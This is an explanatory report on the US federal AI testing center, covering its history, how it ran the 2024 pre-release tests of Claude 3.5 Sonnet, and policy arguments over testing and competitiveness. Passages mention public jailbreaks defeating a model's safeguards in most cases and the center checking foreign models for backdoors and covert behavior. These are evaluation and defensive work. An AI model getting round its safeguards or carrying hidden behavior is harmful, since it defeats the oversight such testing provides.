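# Federal AI safety testing and US competitiveness

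## The federal AI testing center and how it has changed since 2023

The United States government tests advanced AI models through a small unit called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The center's staff study frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Much of their work is measuring what a model can do, and how well its safeguards hold, before the developer releases it to customers or the public. The unit opened in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and took its present name in autumn 2026.

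Since January 2025, the Trump administration has pursued American leadership in AI mainly by removing rules. Supporters of that goal disagree about the testing center. Some think government testing slows American companies down, while others think it makes their products more secure and easier to sell. Much depends on how the testing is designed, especially whether it is voluntary and who can see the results.

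### What the center does

NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists six tasks for the center. The central one is to sign voluntary agreements with AI developers and run unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security. NIST directs the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The list does not include bias or privacy, which many people would also consider part of AI safety.

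A voluntary agreement is a non-binding arrangement under which a developer lets the government test its models. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, noted that the first two such agreements had no legal force. The center therefore cannot block a release. That would take licensing, a rule under which a developer may not release a model without government permission, and nothing in the center's mandate amounts to that. (Executive Order 14409 separately singles out models whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold.)

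The center cannot compel developers to cooperate, but it gets much more access than an ordinary customer. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. This helps because a tester learns little about a model's knowledge of nerve agents if the model refuses every question about them. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests and give feedback through an interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow work in classified settings, although the center's own mandate covers only unclassified tests.

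The center also examines models whose developers have signed no agreement with it. It assesses the capabilities of foreign systems, chiefly Chinese ones, checks them for backdoors and other covert behavior, and studies how widely foreign AI is spreading. In 2026 it assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so the center does not need the developer's cooperation to test one.

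The center's mandate also includes writing guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, helping industry develop voluntary standards, and representing American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The same office therefore tests American companies' models and argues for those companies abroad. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

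### One test, from access to report

In autumn 2024 the American institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model before its release on October 22. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) then described the testing in a technical report. The model is long out of date, but the procedure shows what a government test involves.

Anthropic gave both institutes access for a limited period. Staff began with trial runs on a "development set" of tasks and checked the results by hand for faults in the set-up, such as unclear prompts or missing software, that could make the model appear weaker than it was. They corrected the prompts and test environments, ran the full set of tests, reviewed the results and wrote up their findings. They still found a few bugs in the test tasks at the last stage. The institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the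 model's release and published the full report on November 19, four weeks after the release.

The tests covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. Some were multiple-choice questions. In many others the model worked as an agent, taking a series of actions with software tools. At each step, the testers' program sent the model a description of the task, a list of the available tools and a record of every step so far. The model replied with some reasoning and a proposed action. The program turned that action into a command, ran it in a sandbox closed off from other systems, and added the output to the next prompt. This continued until the model finished or ran out of steps. For hacking tasks the tools included a command line, a Python interpreter and Ghidra, a program for taking compiled software apart.

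NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that the model solved 32.5% of 40 publicly available hacking challenges, against 35% for the best of the older models that the American testers ran for comparison, a difference of one challenge. The institutes express uncertainty as a standard error, which is the standard deviation of the task scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks. For a score of 32.5% on 40 pass-or-fail tasks, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the ranking of the two models means very little. Other results were more informative. Without tools, the model fell well short of human experts on most of the biology questions, but with bioinformatics software it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, defeated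 the built-in safeguards in most cases.

The two institutes wrote that readers should not take the results as a sign that the model was, or was not, "safe or appropriate for release". They had tested a narrow set of abilities over a short period, and they expected users to find better techniques and jailbreaks once the model was public. They had also spent far less on running the model than it would cost to pay a person for the same tasks, so the results could understate what a determined user might achieve. This kind of pre-release test gives the developer and the government early information, and the developer decides whether to release the model.

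The second joint report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), published that December, covered OpenAI's model o1. The center's later work has sometimes examined finished products in more depth. In 2025 its staff found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of hearing about them, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

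### From AISI to CAISSI

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, just after President Biden signed an executive order on the safe development and use of AI. The institute's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, came on August 29, 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company promised access to its major new models before and after release, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements in return. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, presented testing as an aid to industry, saying, "Safety is essential to fueling breakthrough technological innovation."

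President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. The institute survived the rescission, as Fortune (2025) pointed out, but its position quickly looked precarious. Its leader left in early February, and the administration kept its staff out of that month's international AI summit in Paris. News of mass layoffs at NIST followed on February 19. Axios' *Scoop* put the planned number at 497, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of the agency's semiconductor programs. It called the AI institute "gutted", and Fortune judged it "effectively done for".

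These were reports of a plan, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) included a caution from some of its sources that officials had not yet settled the final scope. On March 3, NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, about a seventh of the reported figure and roughly 2% of its staff of some 3,400. Axios (2025) reported that 42 of them worked in the offices carrying out the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes semiconductor manufacturing, and that none of the 73 were technical staff. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) gave the same totals but described the 42 differently, as people hired under the act's provisions, which also let NIST recruit specialists in critical technologies. The figure of 497 comes from the reported plan and should not be cited as the size of the cut. The count of 73 excludes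 people who resigned.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the first renaming on June 3, 2025. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." It is unclear which standards he meant, since the institute had only ever tested models by agreement. The task list that followed was less combative. The center would stay inside NIST, keep signing voluntary agreements and keep testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It would also focus closely on foreign systems and work with other parts of the department, including the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls (legal restrictions on sending technology abroad or giving foreign nationals access to it).

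The testing continued for most of the following year with little public attention. In April 2026, the administration hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director and pushed him out after four days. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, cited Washington Post reporting that the White House had only then realized that he had worked at Anthropic. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, took over the same month.

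Under Fall, the center announced its largest expansion on May 5, 2026, adding agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that brought the number of participating developers to five. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that the developers had not released. It had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The timing of the announcement may not have been accidental. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* mentions it alongside reports from the previous day that the administration was considering closer oversight of new models, possibly with clearance before release.

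Fall resigned in July, three months into the job. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on June 30, became the center's acting director and still held both jobs in November.

The second renaming came from a government-wide change in terminology, not from anything in the center's work. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as inaugurating a new era. The Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* says the new term better captures the technology's promise and that the department is updating its communications to match. CAISI became CAISSI. Its six tasks are nearly word for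 word the same as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

In October the administration was planning a more consequential change. It intended to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by the news site The Information. The officials would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, around the time of the Burns affair, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. A White House official attributed the planned move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. On November 8 the Associated Press reported that the administration had asked officials at the center to report informally to a White House office. Both reports suggest closer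 White House oversight of the center, but the details of the informal arrangement remain uncertain because the AP's account rests on two anonymous former officials and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

### Whether "dismantling" is the right word

Frazier (2025), writing in February in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, described the planned NIST layoffs as part of the administration's plans to "dismantle much of the federal government" and warned that the layoffs would probably delay Trump's own AI goals. This was a fair reading of what officials were preparing at the time, but "dismantle" is a poor description of what later happened to the center, since the government signed up three more of the world's leading developers for it to test.

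Observers disagreed about what the first renaming meant. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found the center's primary role "more or less the same", and MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the continuation of its core mission as a sign of bipartisan support. Carvao (2025) disagreed, arguing that the new name marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and global competitiveness. Both readings have partly held up. The tests continued, as FedScoop and MacKenzie expected, but Carvao's concern for public accountability also seems justified, since by August 2026 members of Congress were asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports.

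The growth in agreements is limited evidence of the center's health, because an agreement only permits testing, which also takes staff and money. The institute received $10 million in 2024, when it worked with two developers. The center now works with five and also covers foreign models, but still receives $10 million a year. Staff have left, and it has had no permanent director since July. Its more than 40 evaluations show real activity, but the count does not measure how thorough each one was.

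The center's independence is harder to judge because the law never gave it much. It sits in a cabinet department whose secretary answers to the president, and a secretary was able to rename it by announcement. Its limited protection came from its place in NIST, a measurement agency with a technical culture and some distance from the politics of any single model. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for a law making the center a permanent unit of NIST. Critics of the White House arrangement told the Associated Press they feared officials might alter or mute findings to suit the tech industry. Others argued that closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money, and both groups could be right. No one has produced an example of an altered finding, but the reports are no longer public, so outsiders would have trouble spotting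 one.

The center's leadership, independence from the White House and openness to the public have weakened, but its mandate has survived and its access to companies' models has grown. This matters for any argument about competitiveness because federal testing has continued throughout the successes and failures of American AI companies since January 2025.

### Three meanings of competitiveness

Officials tend to speak of AI competition as a single race, but it combines three things that can change independently. *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan*, from the White House, describes a contest for "global dominance in super intelligence" in which the country with the largest ecosystem will set the world's standards. Another White House document, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, adds the aim of exporting the full American technology stack, "from chips to models to standards".

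Competitiveness can mean technical lead (how far the best American models are ahead of foreign ones), adoption (how widely American hospitals, banks, factories and public agencies use AI), or exports (how much American AI sells abroad). A country might build the best models but use them cautiously at home. It might also lose foreign customers to a rival whose models are slightly worse but much cheaper.

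Testing could affect each of these differently. If a government test delayed a new model by a month, the developer would lose a month of its lead over any competitor that faced no such wait, but a hospital that takes a year to buy software would hardly notice. Published test results might help that hospital choose a product without making any model more capable. A foreign ministry might find an American government test reassuring, or might discount the results if it believed that the White House controlled them. People who say that testing harms or helps competitiveness have usually thought about one of these cases and assumed that the others follow.

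## The case that less federal oversight speeds innovation

On January 23, 2025, three days into his second term, President Trump signed an executive order that made American leadership in AI an explicit reason for removing rules. In *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he attributed the country's lead to free markets, research institutions and entrepreneurs. He told officials to review everything agencies had done under President Biden's revoked AI order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American "dominance". The order is under two pages long. It contains no estimate of what the earlier policies had cost and does not mention the government's testing center, then called the AI Safety Institute (AISI).

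Vice President JD Vance argued at the Paris AI summit on February 11 that the United States leads in AI because it has left developers free to experiment and invest, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) transcribes the speech, in which he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. But he added that concerns about safety do not all "go out the window", in a passage that RedState's *Lightning in a Bottle* (2025) reproduces.

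The free-market R Street Institute praised the speech as a defense of permissionless innovation, the principle that people may build and sell a new technology unless someone shows it does harm. The institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* contrasts this principle with Europe's precautionary approach, which restricts technologies because of harms they might cause, and blames layers of such rules for Europe's weakness in digital industries.

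The administration turned these views into a program in July 2025. Its AI Action Plan, archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It tells agencies to find and repeal rules that needlessly hinder AI, and to review whether past Federal Trade Commission investigations did the same. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said in a statement quoted by News From The States that winning the AI race required leadership in "innovation, infrastructure, and global partnerships". In a Commerce Department statement on the center's June renaming, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already recast it as the AI industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

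Most of this argument concerns binding rules, which the center has no power to make. The case for deregulation needs more specific claims to count against voluntary testing. Analysts made many such claims in 2026, around the time of Executive Order 14409, in which Trump invited developers to give the government early access to models with strong hacking abilities.

### The price of delay

The argument about China seems to be what moved the president. When he called off the signing of an earlier draft in May 2026, he said he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a call that morning from Sacks, who had already left his White House post. Sacks reportedly passed on a worry within the industry that even voluntary review would slow American developers and let China take the lead. That account is second-hand,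 and Sacks may have put it differently.

Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the draft but concede that a company taking part would ship later than one that did not. The draft allowed up to 90 days for review. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. If all six had qualified and used the full 90 days, officials would have had about six models under review at a time. The signed order cut the maximum to 30 days, which lowers that number to about two, still a lot of work for a small office.

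The argument relies on the assumptions that the American lead is short enough for a delay of weeks to matter, and that a later release means slower progress. The second assumption is doubtful, because a developer waiting for test results can keep training its next model and use the finished one internally. It loses sales and user feedback during the wait, but its research does not stop.

Statements by Vance and the White House also weaken the argument. Vance said in Paris that the race would be won "by building", meaning power plants and chip factories. The Action Plan identifies slow adoption, more than any shortage of models, as the main obstacle to benefiting from AI, and lists distrust and the lack of clear risk standards among the causes. If that is right, waiting a month for a new model would do little harm to adoption, and a credible test might help it. The China argument is strongest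 against long or open-ended reviews, and when competitiveness means technical lead.

### Compliance costs and small companies

If complying with a rule costs $1 million a year in lawyers and engineers, a start-up with $5 million in revenue spends a fifth of it on compliance, while a company with $50 billion spends 0.002 percent. Vance gave the example of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. He said, without giving figures, that it left smaller firms with "endless legal compliance costs" and led some to block European users altogether.

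Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, a research center that favors light regulation, applied the same reasoning to Executive Order 14409. In the center's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), he warns of a bottleneck that "only the best-capitalized incumbents can navigate".

This is a problem only if small companies are subject to the rule. The European law applies to businesses of almost any size, but frontier testing applies to very few companies, which already spend far more on training a model than they would on helping officials test it. A start-up that builds billing software on another company's model has nothing to submit.

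There are two serious exceptions. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover a small developer that built an unusually capable model, the kind of challenger Vance wants to protect. Frazier and Rozenshtein raise the second, which is that officials would help choose the "trusted partners" who see a model early, and companies left off the list might be less prepared for new kinds of cyberattack.

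### Fifty sets of state rules

Compliance costs rise when each state writes its own AI law. If Colorado and Texas require different safeguards or reports, a developer selling the same model in both can build two versions, leave one state, or follow the stricter rule everywhere. Following the stricter rule is often cheapest, and it lets one legislature set terms for the whole country. Developers also need lawyers to review every new law, including those that end up requiring no changes.

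State legislatures were considering more than 700 AI bills by the end of February 2025, according to *Comment on Request for Information* (Chilson and Smith, 2025), the Abundance Institute's submission to the Action Plan. Most bills never become law, so that figure is better evidence of uncertainty than of costs.

The Senate stripped a federal moratorium on state AI regulation from the administration's main budget bill in July, Construction Dive reported. The Action Plan, published later that month, proposed steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules but accepted states' right to pass "prudent" ones.

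Trump went further on December 11 with the order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He complained of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that was especially hard on start-ups. He also accused states of regulating beyond their borders and of forcing ideological bias into models, for which he cited Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination.

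An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Trump used indirect means:

- The Attorney General would set up a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Secretary would publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days. States on it would lose access to some of the remaining money in a federal broadband program, as far as the law allowed.
- Agencies would consider making other grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce its law.
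- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that overrode conflicting state rules.

Trump also asked his advisers to draft legislation for Congress. The draft could not override lawful state rules on child safety, data center infrastructure or a state's own use of AI, but this exemption applies only to the proposed legislation, not to the task force. The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by the developer xAI against the Colorado law, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In March 2026 the White House published a four-page legislative framework. *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy* (Chilson, 2026) likened it to the term sheet that opens a business negotiation.

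The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is reasonable, but it supports having a single set of rules, which could be strict. OpenAI has drawn roughly this conclusion. In June 2026, it proposed that Congress write the main provisions of several state laws into federal law, bar the states from adding their own, and strengthen the center, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). In *AI Doesn’t Need a Regulator. It Needs a Referee*, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, proposes that a model meeting the center's best practices for a given risk should be safe from liability under state law for that risk. Both plans treat conflicting state laws as a problem and would give federal testers more to do.

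### Incumbents and the design of tests

Vance told an audience in Paris that those demanding the most aggressive regulation were very often companies with an established advantage. He said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules serve the public or the incumbent.

It is fair to ask that question of OpenAI's proposal. Liccardo's bill would make the answer matter more, because a company that persuaded the center to base best practices on its own methods would gain legal protection that its rivals lacked. Capture could happen without bad faith. The center's staff need the developers' models and often their technical help, so the easiest tests to build may be the ones that suit companies already taking part.

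The suspicion holds only if big companies want oversight, and they do not always want it. The objections that Sacks reportedly took to the president in May also came from within the industry. An incumbent may favor a federal test that shields it from 50 state laws and oppose one that delays its next product. Its position is therefore poor evidence of whether a test is good. That depends on whether outsiders can inspect the criteria and whether the government employs people who can write tests without the companies' help. The Action Plan addresses the second point by recommending that agencies prioritize hiring leading AI researchers.

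### How voluntary review could become permission

Sacks was also reportedly concerned that voluntary review would become licensing in all but name. The Washington Examiner's *America does not need a shadow approval system for AI* (2026), an opinion piece published the day before Trump signed the revised order, describes how anxiety about a new technology in Washington often leads to a task force, then a process, then an expectation that companies will wait for government approval. Stout welcomed the order's explicit rejection of licensing but thought that a review built on classified benchmarks could "grow teeth later", for example if a future administration used it to pressure developers over lawful content.

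Stout's precedents, the government's encryption policies of the 1990s, fit imperfectly because they don't show a voluntary scheme becoming mandatory. The Clipper Chip, a proposed encryption device to which the government would have held the keys, was voluntary for private buyers, and it failed. Export controls on encryption did hamper American companies, but they were compulsory from the start.

More recent events support the argument better. Liu (2026), in *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, points out that an administration that had promised to cut oversight created the first federal review framework for frontier models. Later in June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, and the company took them offline. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls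 the result "a licensing system in disguise". He considers it worse in some ways than the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines, because the FDA has an established process and must decide on technical grounds.

Voluntary review can become permission in this way only if officials can punish a company that refuses. The Anthropic case suggests that they can, but it is awkward evidence against testing. Londoño infers that companies that avoid the tests can expect retaliation, yet he also reports Anthropic's statement that it had worked with officials on testing and been assured that the model was safe. If that is true, the government acted against a company that had cooperated. The power it used came from export law and would have existed without any testing program.

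Frazier and Rozenshtein therefore reply that without formal review, officials would still press for access to models, but through private channels and on terms that varied from case to case. LawAI, a legal research organization, concluded that Congress urgently needed to pass a law because the government had been caught by surprise in the Anthropic episode and had improvised. Londoño also wants a statute, so the critics and defenders of federal review agree more on this point than their language suggests.

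### Measuring harms in advance

Many deregulators doubt that officials can measure the harms they worry about. Chilson and Smith argue that a general-purpose model poses no risk to consumers until someone applies it to a particular task, and they want the White House to check that any federal AI rule reduces "empirical and significant risks". Chilson said in an article on the website of the advocacy group Encode that government pre-approval would create "a false sense of security", because a laboratory cannot reproduce every setting in which people will use a model. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier* makes a similar complaint, that it is hard to say what the intelligence agencies would do in 30 days to make a model safer.

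The doubt is well founded for harms such as bias in hiring, which depend heavily on who uses a model and how. It is weaker for hacking, because a tester can see whether a model breaks into a system. Officials can find some security flaws for the developer to fix within a 30-day review. The center's staff found such flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The Action Plan gives another reason to test. When American models have dangerous abilities, foreign adversaries will probably have them soon afterward.

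Stout argues that models seem to get better at finding software flaws gradually, so the added risk from any single release may be too small to justify a separate review. But small increases add up, and a model only slightly better than the last might be the first that can complete a serious attack unaided. Gradual progress is a good reason to test only every second or third model, or to shorten the tests for minor updates, but a weak reason to stop testing.

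A test result can give people a false sense of security if they take it as a guarantee, which is why the American and British institutes attached a warning to their first joint report.

### Liability, customers and reputation

A company whose product hurts people can expect lawsuits, lost customers and bad publicity, so a government test may give it little more reason to be careful. Chilson and Smith say that before officials issue any AI rule, they should consider whether liability or industry standards could achieve the same goal.

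Liability can replace testing only if victims can make the developer pay for the harm, and the Abundance Institute's own proposals would often prevent that. Chilson and Smith want Congress to limit developers' liability for damage that third parties cause with general-purpose models, and to hold the companies that deploy a model responsible instead. They argue that developers cannot foresee every use, that fear of lawsuits would make them restrict useful features, and that small and open-source developers would suffer most. These are serious arguments, but they weaken the case for relying on liability instead of testing. If a criminal abroad used a model to shut down a hospital's network, the hospital would be unlikely to recover anything from the criminal, and under such a law it could not recover from the developer either.

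Customers can reject a bad product only if they can recognize it. A bank can compare two models on price and speed, but it cannot easily tell which is more likely to leak its data. Londoño's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (2026) explains that an outside evaluation gives a business a second opinion on the developer's claims, which helps it work out whether a failure came from the model or from its own installation. Londoño was criticizing the administration for keeping its testing framework secret, but his reasoning implies that tests can strengthen market discipline if buyers can see the results.

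### Divisions among the deregulators

People who want less regulation disagree about the center. The Action Plan criticized red tape but gave the center a part in more than a dozen recommendations. It confirmed the center's existing work on frontier and foreign models. It also called for the center to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, help write guidelines for other agencies to run their own evaluations, and help set security standards for data centers. The R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan* approved of keeping the government at the forefront of testing frontier models for national security risks.

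Chilson and Smith came closest to proposing to abolish the center. In March 2025 they asked the administration to rename it the AI Standards Institute and merge it back into NIST's general structure. They thought it had drifted into controversial policy decisions that belonged to elected officials, and that this would damage its work on standards. Within three months Lutnick replaced "Safety" with "Standards" in the name, but he kept the center as a separate unit.

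Others on the free-market side have come to see the center as protection against stricter regulation. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, argued in May 2026 that the government did not need coercive powers because the center already ran rigorous voluntary tests. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner that month described the center as an "early alert system" that gives some independent support to companies' safety claims. LawAI makes a related case for "radical optionality," in which governments avoid overregulation for now while quickly building the institutions and expertise to respond if the risks grow. A supporter of deregulation could accept most of that, although Stout might reply that building the capacity to regulate tends to lead to binding rules.

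The president's coalition is also split. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent belonged to a White House faction that wanted the May order signed. Days before Trump postponed it, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other MAGA figures had urged him to make testing of advanced models mandatory.

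## The case that weakening public testing hurts competitiveness

When news broke in February 2025 that the administration planned mass layoffs at NIST, critics said the plan conflicted with President Trump's own goal of American leadership in AI. NIST houses the government's testing center, then called the AI Safety Institute (AISI). Frazier argued that the agency's staff had helped build the American lead, and that without them the government would be slower to see where to invest next. In The Hill's *Potential cuts at AI Safety Institute stoke concerns in tech industry*, Jason Corso, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, called the policy "almost like a Trojan horse" because it promised leadership while dismantling the federal funding that supported it.

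Other critics made claims of very different strength. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, quoted Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, as saying that closing the center "would do nothing to make U.S. AI companies more competitive". Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called cutting NIST "a gift to China". Carson's claim is harder to support because it requires showing that NIST gave American companies something they would miss, while Givens's requires showing only that a voluntary tester was not holding anyone back.

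### What companies have asked for

Technology companies were lobbying for the center well before the layoffs. In October 2024, the technology trade association ITI and Carson's group, ARI, sent congressional leaders a letter with more than 60 signers (ITI and ARI, 2024). The signers included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Lockheed Martin and the National Retail Federation. They wanted a law authorizing the center and funding it to test models before release, but Congress did not pass one.

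The requests became more cautious after Trump took office. In March 2025 eight groups, including TechNet and the start-up association Engine, warned Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that shrinking NIST would affect the American AI industry's ability to lead. Their letter, i2Coalition's *Advancing American AI Leadership* (2025), credits Trump's first term with starting the agency's AI work. It does not name the center or use the word "safety", so it is better evidence of support for voluntary standards than of support for testing models. In a submission to the White House that month, Anthropic (2025) asked more directly, urging the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute and build on its agreements with developers. The company also signed a letter on NIST's budget that Public Knowledge (2025) published in May.

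Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) sent the equivalent letter to House appropriators in April 2026. The software company Workday and a large software trade group signed it, but no leading developer did. OpenAI made its own request in June, in a blueprint that asks Congress to make the center permanent, fund it properly, let it hire quickly at competitive pay and give it access to classified computers.

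### Measurement as a public good

A published method for testing AI is close to a public good, because one person can use it without leaving less for others and its producer cannot easily charge for it. Suppose a reliable test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons costs $5 million to develop and is worth $2 million to each of five developers. The test is worth $10 million to them together, but any one of them would lose $3 million by paying for it alone, so each has a reason to wait for the others. If the government pays, all five can use the test, and so can their customers.

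The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* explains why customers might care about testing. A company that builds a medical assistant on someone else's model needs to know that the assistant will not recommend something harmful, but current methods of predicting a model's behavior are inconsistent.

If this argument is right, companies in many industries should rely on government methods and object to losing them, and some do. Axios' *Industry urges Lutnick to keep AI risk framework* (2026) reports that tech, banking, auto and cable groups asked Lutnick not to change NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidelines on which their members had spent time and money. But NIST published that framework before the center existed, and it is advice for organizations that use AI, so we can't tell from the letter whether a bank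 would object to losing the center's tests of frontier models.

Private testers also do more than the theory predicts. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) makes the case for a public tester, but one of its best examples comes from a private one. The security firm Enkrypt AI tested a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and reported that it was more likely than comparable American models to produce malicious code and other harmful material. A security firm has an obvious reason to publish such a finding. It has less reason to make its tests comparable with everyone else's, so the public-good argument is most convincing for that work.

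The argument also depends on publication. A result that only the developer and a few officials can see may improve one product, but nobody else can build on it. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) described reports that officials had told the center to stop publishing its findings. If the reports are accurate, those officials removed much of the wider benefit of testing without cutting the center's budget.

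### Classified knowledge

A tester who asks a model how to make a nerve agent has to know whether the answer would work. Many of the people best able to judge this are in government, and secrecy rules may prevent them from sharing what they know with a company. OpenAI's blueprint lists classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing among the things that "no private company can replicate".

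The link to competitiveness is indirect. A developer that cannot tell a dangerous answer from a harmless one may block the whole subject, which makes its product worse for ordinary chemists. In a letter to OpenAI, the chairman of a House cybersecurity subcommittee noted a similar problem, that safeguards against misuse can also stop network defenders from using a model (Ogles, 2026). An official who knew exactly which details made an answer dangerous could, in principle, help a company block less.

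The best evidence would be a case of government testers using secret information to find a danger that the developer had missed. The public record has no clear example. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its own tests had shown Claude 3.7 Sonnet getting better at helping with parts of biological weapons development, and that exercises with the American and British institutes had validated the finding. Those exercises were useful, but they confirmed something the company already knew. The center also found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, but NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* credits it with experts in machine learning and cybersecurity, whom a company could also hire. The more impressive cases may be classified.

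Weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies hold most of the knowledge needed to test models for these dangers, so the government could abolish the center and still do the testing. Executive Order 14409 gives the classified testing to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). That only works if those agencies have enough staff and expertise. CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The Brennan Center also doubts that the Treasury has the expertise to lead.

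### One federal test in place of many

Frazier predicted that the NIST layoffs would encourage states to regulate AI, because legislators would conclude that the federal government could no longer do it. By August 2026 three states had passed laws on frontier models, according to a report by Americans for Responsible Innovation. That fits the prediction but does little to confirm it, because legislatures were already considering more than 700 AI bills that February.

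Under OpenAI's plan, one national standard would replace those laws, with the center as its main technical body. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), an article by OpenAI's head of global affairs, adds that this could lay the groundwork for an American-led global framework. The plan would appeal to developers because they would prepare one set of evidence for one group of experts.

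A federal test saves money only if other governments accept its result in place of their own. The joint American and British tests of 2024 are an encouraging precedent, since one exercise served two governments. But a federal hacking test replaces none of the state requirements that OpenAI (2026) describes, which are public reports on catastrophic risks, reports of safety incidents and protection for whistleblowers.

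The saving would therefore come from overriding the state laws, which Congress could do without a tester. A draft House bill, covered in Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026), pairs an override with testing. The reason is probably political, because members reluctant to cancel state protections want something to replace them. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that the replacement could arrive late, since Congress can override a state law in one vote but the center would need years to develop the measurements. If Congress funded the tester but left the state laws alone, developers would have one more set of requirements to meet.

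### Influence over international standards

Lutnick himself made the argument about standards at his confirmation hearing. Meyer quotes him praising NIST's scientists and saying of AI, "Set those standards so the world heeds our standards". The signers of the October 2024 letter warned that the United States could either lead through its own institute or let other countries write the rules.

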